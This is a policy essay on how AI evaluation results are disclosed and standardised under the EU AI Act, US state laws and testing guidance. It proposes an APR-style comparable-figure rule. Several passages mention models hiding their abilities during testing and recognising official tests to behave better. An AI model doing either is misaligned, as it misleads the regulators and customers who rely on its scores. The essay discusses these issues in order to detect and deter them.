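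These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission had to wait until 2 August 2026 to enforce them. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million.)

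Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### What the Code of Practice adds

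The Act describes developers' duties only briefly, so the European Commission had independent experts write the more detailed *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to meet them. It has a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

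The chapter's appendix on elicitation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the closest EU rules come to regulating test settings. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must reduce the risk that testers draw out too little of what the model can do or that the model hides its abilities. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what people who might misuse the model could manage, and the tools and scaffold that ordinary users are likely to have.

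The Code lists settings that testers might adjust, including the computing budget, tools, scaffold, prompts and extra training, but it doesn't fix a value for any of them. It comes closest in advising that evaluation teams should usually have at least 20 business days.

A minimum level of effort helps a safety regulator, because a developer can't meet it with one careless attempt at each task, but it doesn't make results comparable. Suppose two developers use the same 100 biology questions. One allows five attempts and a web search, and its model scores 55%. The other allows 50 attempts after extra training, and its model scores 70%. Both can argue that their methods are state of the art, but the AI Office can't tell which model is more capable.

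The Code's wording leaves developers room to choose their test settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with what eight developers had reported. It notes, for example, pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. The Code does not specify the five attempts used in pass@5.

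### The Model Report and its readers

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each new model that falls under the chapter. Among other things, it has to contain:

- all test results that help to explain the model's systemic risks;
- the tasks, the scoring method and the way testers elicited the model;
- how the scores compare between versions of the model, between test settings and, where possible, with human scores;
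- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that the testers had.

This disclosure requirement is demanding. A developer that had tested a model once with a single attempt and again with ten attempts and tools would have to report how the two scores compared. An official reading the report would know far more about a score than the public usually learns when one is published.

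The Code does not require a common figure for risk. Developers may express risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate", or in another adequate format. They also define their own risk tiers, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high". They must leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimated the model.

The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim version. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. Signatories publish a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary need only describe the results at a high level. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but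 a customer choosing between two models may not see any of the evaluation settings, whereas a borrower finds the APR in the contract.

In one situation, benchmark scores can directly reduce a developer's duties. The developer can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Because the developer needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model, it will usually choose one of its own, and it can test both in the same way. But the Code names no benchmarks for this comparison and does not expressly require identical settings. A developer that put less effort into testing the new model could get a lower score and an exemption it doesn't deserve. The general rules on elicitation should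 prevent this if the AI Office has enough staff to notice. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit.

### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties concerning test results apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

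When one of these larger companies releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company also has to publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses its own risk thresholds and how it takes national and international standards into account.

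SB 53 requires less information than the EU Code but makes more of it public. It doesn't list settings that a developer must report, such as the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools or the computing budget. A developer could probably comply by naming its tests, reporting that the model stayed below the threshold and adding a few paragraphs of explanation. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published.

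The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This may deter a developer from presenting a weak test as a thorough one. But two honest developers can still choose different tests.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, with similar requirements for public frameworks and reports. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI safety office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law prescribes the settings developers must use in their tests.

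The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI rules that the administration considers too burdensome.

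Two parts of the order bear directly on test results. It tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. This standard could be stricter or weaker than SB 53. The order also targets state laws that may violate free speech by requiring disclosures from developers. Small-business financiers made a similar argument against California's estimated APR requirement, and a federal court rejected it in 2023. That ruling doesn't settle the question for AI, because a court may find a summary of a company's views on catastrophic risk less factual than the price of a loan.

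### Official testing guidance

Government institutes have published more technical advice than the legislators have. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency NIST, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary. The center also has a template for evaluation reports.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own best-practice document in July. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It guides evaluators through choosing a test, designing the protocol, writing the code, and running and debugging the evaluation. Designing the protocol includes elicitation experiments, which help evaluators learn how to get a model's best performance. The document advises evaluators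 on how to choose settings, so two careful evaluators could follow it and choose different ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute gives a reason for leaving the choice open. It describes elicitation as partly a craft and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its evaluation scientists spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments. If methods transfer poorly, a fixed setting that draws out nearly everything one model can do may draw out much less from another. This is a serious problem for a regulator looking for dangerous abilities, but it matters less to a customer who plans to use every model in the same simple way.

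*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes reporting a confidence interval with almost every result.

In the post's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly where the score might fall on another set of similar questions. For a rival that answers 87 correctly, the interval would be about 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap so much that a buyer can learn very little from the four-point lead. Testers who gave both models the same questions can compare them more precisely by going question by question, but readers can't do this with two published percentages.

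ISED also says evaluators should withhold from the public dangerous material, methods for getting past safeguards, and a large share of the test questions, since developers might otherwise train models on those questions. Governments and developers could see more than the public. The post says standardisation can help people compare results, but warns that overly rigid rules may encourage gaming or hold back innovation. Lenders' efforts to keep charges out of the APR support the concern about gaming.

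### Four reporting schemes

Researchers have also designed standard forms for reporting evaluations. The table compares four of them.

| Scheme | What it records | How its designers developed it |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards (2025) | Types of input and output; languages; the ability, metric and prompting method for each benchmark; safety tests; footnotes | A literature survey, then trial cards for three models |
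| Evaluation Cards (2026) | 28 fields on the benchmark's purpose and design, the test run, and who reported the result | A review that selected 52 of 748 papers, and 12 interviews |
| Audit Cards (2025) | Who tested what, and how; access and resources; integrity of the process; review; also justifications, assumptions and limitations | A review of 25 papers, and 10 interviews |
| STREAM (2025) | Relevance to a threat; test design and scoring; elicitation; model and baseline performance; interpretation | Consultation with 23 experts |

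The schemes differ most in who does the work. A developer fills in an EvalCard when it releases a model, and Dhar and colleagues kept the form short so that small teams would use it. Reuel and colleagues doubted that people would fill in more forms, so their Evaluation Cards rely on software that collects published results and shows readers what is missing, without giving grades or pass marks. Auditors would complete an Audit Card or add the same information to an existing report.

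STREAM covers a narrower field. It is a standard for developers' published model reports, and its first version deals with chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, a report should state which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and how the testers elicited its capabilities. It should also include a baseline, such as the score of human experts, because 60% on a virology test means little to a reader who doesn't know whether virologists get 30% or 90%. The standard comes with worked examples and a three-page template.

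### What real reports leave out

Reports usually describe the test better than the conditions under which it was run. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside organisations. On each item, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Item | Average score (out of 2) |
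|---|---|
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the testers carried it out | 1.15 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Testers' access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as how testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the testers' access or resources, such as computing power and time. None described what would make its results out of date, which is a serious omission when a model can change within months. Practice varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents receiving average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. These scores measure openness rather than the quality of the testing, so a report could get full marks for the item on review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying this.

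Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two called for reports to state the testers' access and resources. One was the EU AI Act, read together with a draft of its Code, and this combination also got credit on all the other items. The final Code kept the requirement on access and resources, so the AI Office should now receive this information for models under the safety chapter. Most earlier reports left it out.

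The larger audit by Reuel and colleagues found that even basic settings were missing. For 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, no report gave the temperature. For tests of agents, which act over many steps with tools, no report gave the plan and limits for the run. The typical benchmark had information in only 10.7% of the fields on the card. This figure probably makes reporting look worse than it is, because the software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some of the missing information may be in papers it didn't collect. The missing settings are better evidence, because a reader of the published results wouldn't find them either.

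An openly reported average can still hide a failure. When Dhar and colleagues made a card for OLMo 2, which comes from a project known for publishing unusually full details, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six sets of tests. A model could get that average by scoring 95 on five sets and about 9 on the sixth. Dhar and colleagues also worry about "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering. A developer could easily do this under a law that requires only a summary, as California's does.

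### Sorting the rules by remedy

The table sorts the laws, the guidance and the schemes by the three remedies.

| Text | Disclosure of settings | Common setting | One number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, mainly to the AI Office | No, only a minimum level of effort | No |
| California's SB 53 | Public summaries, with no list of settings | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No |
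| Official guidance | Yes, voluntary | No | No |
| EvalCards | Metric and prompting method | Partly, by asking for a zero-shot score | No |
| Evaluation Cards, Audit Cards and STREAM | Yes, voluntary | No | No |

EvalCards is the only one that asks for any common test condition.

The EU's AI Act resembles its 1986 rule on consumer credit, which required an annual rate before there was a common formula. The Act refers to "standardised protocols" without specifying what they are. A harmonised European standard, which the Act provides for, could specify them, and developers can rely on a code of practice until one exists. But in 1986 several countries already had a working formula that the others could adopt, whereas the UK institute had to standardise elicitation experiments even among its own teams.

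## What would a comparable-figure rule for AI evaluations contain?

A comparable-figure rule would make AI developers test their models in the same way and publish the same figures. The version described here is inferred from the credit rules rather than taken from a bill, although parts of it already operate voluntarily. For example, the industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computers train and run AI models, and its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* restrict how companies may compare and advertise the results. The UK's AI Security Institute is more cautious about setting rules for AI models themselves. It wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

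### Which settings to fix

An AI rule would need a list of evaluation settings, much as the APR has a list of charges. For each setting, the regulator would either fix a value or let developers choose one and declare it. Developers could exploit any setting missing from the list, as card issuers did with fees the APR leaves out.

The list has to cover details that readers rarely think about, such as the test software and the company hosting the model. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for recording results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model whose reported score on the benchmark MMLU was 63.7 with one set of test software and 48.8 with another. The regulator would therefore have to supply the software as well as the questions. A host may also run a compressed or badly configured copy of the model that performs worse than the original, according to *Best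 Practice* (2026), the guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

Grading is the easiest part to standardise. NAAIMES says evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Whether they should also use the same prompt depends on their purpose, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. The rule would therefore need both an ordinary reference protocol and a strong-effort protocol.

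| Setting | Reference protocol | Strong-effort protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, test software, grading | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model version | The one on sale | The most capable one, without safeguards |
| Prompt and scaffold | Fixed | Developer's choice, declared |
| Attempts per task | One | A fixed higher number, such as eight |
| Tools | Few or none, fixed | A wide set, fixed |
| Computing budget | Fixed near what customers usually pay | Fixed at a high level |
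| Extra training | None for the test | Allowed on practice tasks, declared |

The law would have to make every field compulsory for the settings that developers choose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the voluntary STREAM standard. All three gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and the whole industry documented elicitation poorly. Developers could easily fill some of these gaps by including the kinds of details their competitors already report.

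### Typical use and strong effort

The figure for comparing capabilities should come from a typical setting, with one attempt and an ordinary budget, because that is closest to what most customers will get.

A danger test is different because a model that fails a task, such as one that would help someone build a weapon, might have completed it if the testers had tried harder. Completing the task does show that the model has the ability, so the score is a lower limit on what the model can do. Testing at a typical setting may put that limit far below the most that anyone could get out of the model. More effort brings the score closer to that maximum, though testers can never be sure they have reached it.

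The strong-effort protocol can't require the same prompt and scaffold for every model without handicapping some of them, but it can give each developer the same tools, budget and number of attempts to use as it likes. The results would show what each model can do with equal resources and its developer's best methods. They would be less comparable than results from the reference protocol, because some developers are better at elicitation than others.

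MLPerf has used a similar compromise for years. Its "closed" division has strict controls to allow like-for-like comparison, while its "open" division gives companies more freedom but produces results that are not directly comparable (AIwire, 2025). Under the MLCommons guidelines, anyone who compares an open result with a closed one must identify every way the open result would not qualify as closed.

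Developers would publish the scores from both settings together, as lenders must state both a rate and a total. Model rankings can reverse between settings, and a reader who sees both scores can tell when they have.

### Two invented developers

Suppose developer A advertises a score of 62% and developer B advertises 55%. A gave its model tools and eight attempts at each task, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. B allowed one attempt and no tools. Under the rule, both must test on the same 500 tasks. The reference protocol allows one attempt without tools, and the strong-effort protocol allows eight attempts with tools.

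| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 62% | 55% |
| Reference protocol | 44% (± 4.4 points) | 55% (± 4.4 points) |
| Strong-effort protocol | 62% (± 4.3 points) | 71% (± 4.0 points) |

The advertisements put A ahead by 7 points, but B leads by 11 under the reference protocol and by 9 under the strong-effort protocol. Neither company lied, but A tested its model with extra attempts and tools, which add 18 points to its model's score and 16 to B's.

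The margins are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a decimal and n is the number of tasks. For A's 44%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 500), or about 0.044.

A reader who wants to know whether B is really better needs the margin for the difference between the scores. If the two results were independent, that margin would be √(4.4² + 4.4²), or about 6.2 points, and B's lead would lie between roughly 5 and 17 points. But the models attempted the same tasks, so the regulator can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing them task by task. Suppose both models solve 180 of the tasks, A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 95. The margin then falls to about 4.5 points. This is a good reason to make developers submit the result of every task and not just the average.

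The rule could also forbid companies from advertising a lead smaller than its margin of error. B could advertise its 11-point lead, but a company that led by 2 points on 500 tasks usually could not.

Each score should come with the average cost per task, because A's advertisement may have been useful to some customers. Suppose A charges $0.10 an attempt, including tools, and B charges $1. Eight attempts at each task with A's model cost $0.80 and solve 62% of the tasks, while one attempt with B's costs $1 and solves 55%. A customer who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program to see if it works, would solve more tasks for less money with A. The rule should let A keep advertising its 62%, as long as it prints the settings and the official 44% beside it.

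### How much error to allow

A disclosed APR may differ from the exact figure by up to an eighth of a percentage point. An AI evaluation has no exact score against which to measure such a tolerance, so the rule would need a confidence interval to show how much the result depends on which tasks the testers happened to choose, and a separate limit on how far a rerun of the same tasks may differ from the published score.

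Halving the margin of a confidence interval takes four times as many tasks, so reducing it from 4.4 points to 2.2 would take 2,000 tasks, and a margin of one point would take about 9,600. Better statistical methods can help a little. NIST tried a more elaborate statistical model on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. A regulator would still have to accept margins far wider than the APR's tolerance.

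The rerun limit can be tighter, because the tasks stay the same and only the model's answers vary. Suppose B's model always solves 225 of the 500 tasks, never solves 175 and has an even chance on each of the other 100, so it averages 55%. With a limit of 3 points and one attempt at each task, roughly one honest developer in 30 would fail a rerun by chance, so a failure should lead to another rerun before any penalty. Averaging four attempts at each task would halve the typical difference between runs.

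A larger gap would suggest that the developer used a different model, different settings or a mistaken calculation.

### Who runs the test

Outsiders can't recalculate an AI score from a document the way they can an APR, so the rule has to specify who may rerun the model and what access they get.

A government institute could run every official test itself. NIST made a start in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the programme as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with large models that handle both images and text, and will withhold the test data from them beforehand. This is close to an official examination, but a narrow one. An institute that tested every major model for every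 important risk would need far more people than the 36 in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit.

A government tester also has to publish its methods, including the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rule, though it can keep the questions secret. Outsiders can't interpret a score from a protocol they have never seen. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

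Accredited private testers could share the work if they were independent enough. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, payment should not depend on the findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control. These conditions would suit accredited testers too, but a developer that chooses its own tester can still favour a lenient one. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers and setting their fees. The EU AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators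 of General-Purpose AI models*.

MLPerf takes the opposite approach to conflicts of interest. Competitors sit on its review committee and may vote even on their own submissions, on the theory that their interests balance. This probably works for tests of computer speed, where each company has a strong motive to expose a rival's exaggeration. It looks riskier for tests of how dangerous a model is, because AI developers may all prefer an easy test.

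### Keeping two secrets at once

Secrecy also complicates outside testing. Testers don't want to share their questions, because the developer might train on them, and developers don't want to share their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the testers.

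A pilot in August 2026 showed one way to do it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google ran a model and an outside evaluator's test together in a sealed computing environment. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, Google could not see the questions, and cryptographic checks confirmed that both stayed private. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own questions.

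The pilot weakens the claim that secrecy makes official testing impossible. But it used a small model on Google's own cloud service, so a regulator would want to see the method work with a developer's strongest model and on computers the developer doesn't run.

Double-blind testing would still need proof that the developer submitted the right model. The developer could register a fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The tester could check the fingerprint before each run, and the regulator could later check that customers were getting a model with the same one.

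Several AI companies have promised outsiders more access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. A reference protocol would be part of the answer, since two evaluators with excellent access can still choose different tests.

### Letting developers test themselves

The cheapest arrangement would leave the routine tests to developers and have the regulator audit some of them. MLPerf has a detailed procedure for this, set out by Jiang, in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*. In outline, it works like this:

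1. The auditor and the company sign a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor gets remote access to the company's computer.
2. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the ones the company declared, and that the product is really on the market. It must have a price and must have reached at least one outside customer.
3. The auditor picks benchmarks, at random if desired, and the company helps to run them again.
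4. The auditor compares the results with the published ones. By convention, a difference of 2% counts as material.
5. The auditor inspects the code for forbidden shortcuts.

An audit takes from four hours to several days. One of the checks on shortcuts tests whether the software is reusing stored answers. The auditor asks the company to damage the AI model slightly and run the test again. The computer should run about as fast as before but give bad answers. If the answers stay good, they probably didn't come from the model.

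An auditor of AI scores could adapt this check by rewording the questions or changing the numbers in them. A model that had learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that had memorised the answers would do much worse. The market check would need no adapting. Under it, OpenAI could still have published the score of its December 2024 version of o3, but not as the official score of the different model it later sold.

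If a company breaks the messaging rules, MLCommons requires it to take the material down within three business days of notice. MLCommons can also demand corrections, criticise the company in public, bar it from future submissions and permanently mark its results as non-compliant. It enforces the rules through its trademark and its control over official submissions, so it cannot enforce them against a company that advertises results from some other benchmark. A law would cover that company too, and could add fines.

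The early Truth in Lending Act shows why penalties should depend on how serious the error is. A developer that reports 55.2% instead of 55.1% should only have to correct the figure. The regulator should impose fines for results outside the rerun limit and for undeclared settings. It should keep a dated record of every change, so that a developer can't quietly revise its scores on the day of an announcement, as OpenAI did with Astra.

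### What companies could still publish

The MLPerf rules allow unofficial results, but companies have to label each one "unverified". MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which cover its AI safety benchmark, prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. The "unverified" label is the better model for a general law, because a ban would stop customers and researchers from reporting problems that the official test had missed. A ban may still suit one organisation that wants to protect the name of its test.

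Developers should have to publish the comparable figure whenever they release a model, whether or not they mention a test. Otherwise they could escape the rule by not naming a benchmark, as British lenders avoid the phrases that would require them to show an APR.

MLPerf's rules also let anyone combine results from several of its benchmarks if they explain how they did it, but they may not present the combination as an official result. An AI rule could treat overall indexes the same way. Epoch AI could go on publishing its index, and the government would not have to decide how much each benchmark should count.

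### What it would cost

Running leading models on difficult tests is expensive, but the companies that build the models can afford it. ARC Prize's run of Astra, for example, cost $38,000. That is less than 0.01% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's main duties apply.

The strong-effort protocol costs more. If each attempt at a long software task costs $50, one attempt at each of 500 tasks would cost $25,000, and eight attempts at each would cost $200,000. Extra training and the staff who build a good scaffold would add to the cost. A large developer could still afford this for every important benchmark, but a company with ten employees could not.

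Reporting a confidence interval would let small developers test more cheaply. A developer that ran a random 125 of the 500 tasks would pay a quarter as much, and its margin would double to about 8.7 points. Readers would see the wide margin and could judge whether the result was precise enough. NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. They probably should for comparing products, but a danger test needs all its tasks. Few small companies train models powerful enough to require a danger test, and the law could exempt the rest from the strong-effort protocol.

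Retesting after frequent updates could cost more than testing a new model. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that any change that affects how a system works from start to finish makes it a different system for the benchmark's purposes. This is logical, but a developer that changed its product every week and spent $200,000 on each retest would pay $10.4 million a year for one benchmark. A more practical rule would require a full retest when the weights change substantially and spot checks after smaller updates.

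These costs would partly reach customers, as the cost of complying with the Truth in Lending Act seems to have reached borrowers.

### Training to the test

If every developer has to publish the same score, all of them will try to raise it, and some will do so without making their models more useful. The best defence is to let developers practise on public tasks and score their models on secret ones. AILuminate works this way, with more than 24,000 test questions in each language, some public and others reserved for official results.

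A regulator can also use the public tasks to detect the problem. ISED suggests comparing a model's score on published questions with its score on questions the testers have held back. If a model got 80% on 500 public tasks and 55% on 500 secret ones of the same difficulty, it would almost certainly have trained on the public ones or close copies.

Strong-effort testing raises a milder version of the same problem, because testers try many prompts and scaffolds and keep the best. NAAIMES calls choosing settings on the tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final test. With 500 tasks, this would leave only 100 to 150 for the score and widen the margin of error to between 8 and 10 points. The regulator should therefore write separate tasks for tuning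 and keep all 500 for the final run.

Secret tasks don't help much if a model recognises the style of an official test and behaves better during it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any signs that a model recognised the test alongside the results, and warns that a model may do so without showing it. A rule could make this report compulsory for safety results. Readers could then see when to distrust a good score, though they still wouldn't know how the model would have scored if it hadn't recognised the test.

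### Publishing dangerous detail

Publishing the tasks from an official test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. The protocol can be public, because knowing that testers allowed eight attempts and a web search is harmless. ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they created and validated a sensitive set of tasks, and perhaps add some made-up examples, without releasing the set.

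The score may need protection too, since criminals could use a high one to choose a model. The public report could give the date, the tester and whether the model stayed below the legal limit, while the regulator received the exact figure. That would be enough for comparison, because the regulator is the main reader of danger scores and would have them from every developer. The public would have to take more on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions, and the same objection applies to secret danger scores. Independent testing therefore matters more for these results than for scores that customers can roughly check by using the product.

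### Freezing a poor measure

The statute should contain only the duty to publish and the two kinds of protocol. An agency would choose the tasks and set the values, much as the European Commission may add or amend assumptions for the APR without a new directive. If the statute named a benchmark, models could saturate it before the legislature replaced it, which would make the law useless.

The agency would also need a rule for replacing tests. For example, it could retire a benchmark once several models had scored above 90%, and have developers run both the old and new versions for one round so that statisticians could link the scores. MLCommons publishes a table showing which versions of its benchmarks are compatible, and forbids comparing results from incompatible versions.

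A stronger version of this objection is that an official test may be poor from the start, and buyers may trust it more because it is official. This could well happen if, for instance, a test of short legal questions became the standard figure for legal work and law firms then chose a model that handles long contracts badly. The regulator could reduce the harm by naming the test after its tasks ("500 short legal questions") rather than an ability ("legal reasoning"). Customers would still be better off than they are with company charts, which often use the same benchmarks but run them with different settings.

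### Scores as legal triggers

Once an official score exists, legislators will want to attach duties to it, such as stricter security for any model that reaches 60% on a danger test. A sharp limit would be unfair because the margin of error can put a model on the wrong side of it in either direction. On a test of 500 tasks, a model that would solve 58% of all such tasks has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 60% or more, and a model that would solve 62% has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below 60%.

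A trigger also reverses the developer's incentive. A company wants a high score when it is advertising, but if a score of 60% brings new duties, it wants to score just below that, and the easiest way is to put little effort into the test. Official or accredited testers should therefore run any test that triggers legal duties, even if developers run the others.

Officials found the US mortgage APR hard to improve once other laws relied on it. This suggests that AI law should decide who must comply with stricter rules by using its own danger test, separate from the published scores and with its own version number. The agency could then improve the scores without changing who those rules cover.

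The regulator could also apply the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval, since missing a capable model is the more dangerous mistake. A model that scored 56% on 500 tasks would then count as having reached 60%, because its interval extends to 60.4%. A developer that disagreed could pay for a test on 2,000 tasks. If the model scored 56% again, the margin would be 2.2 points, and the stricter duties would not apply.
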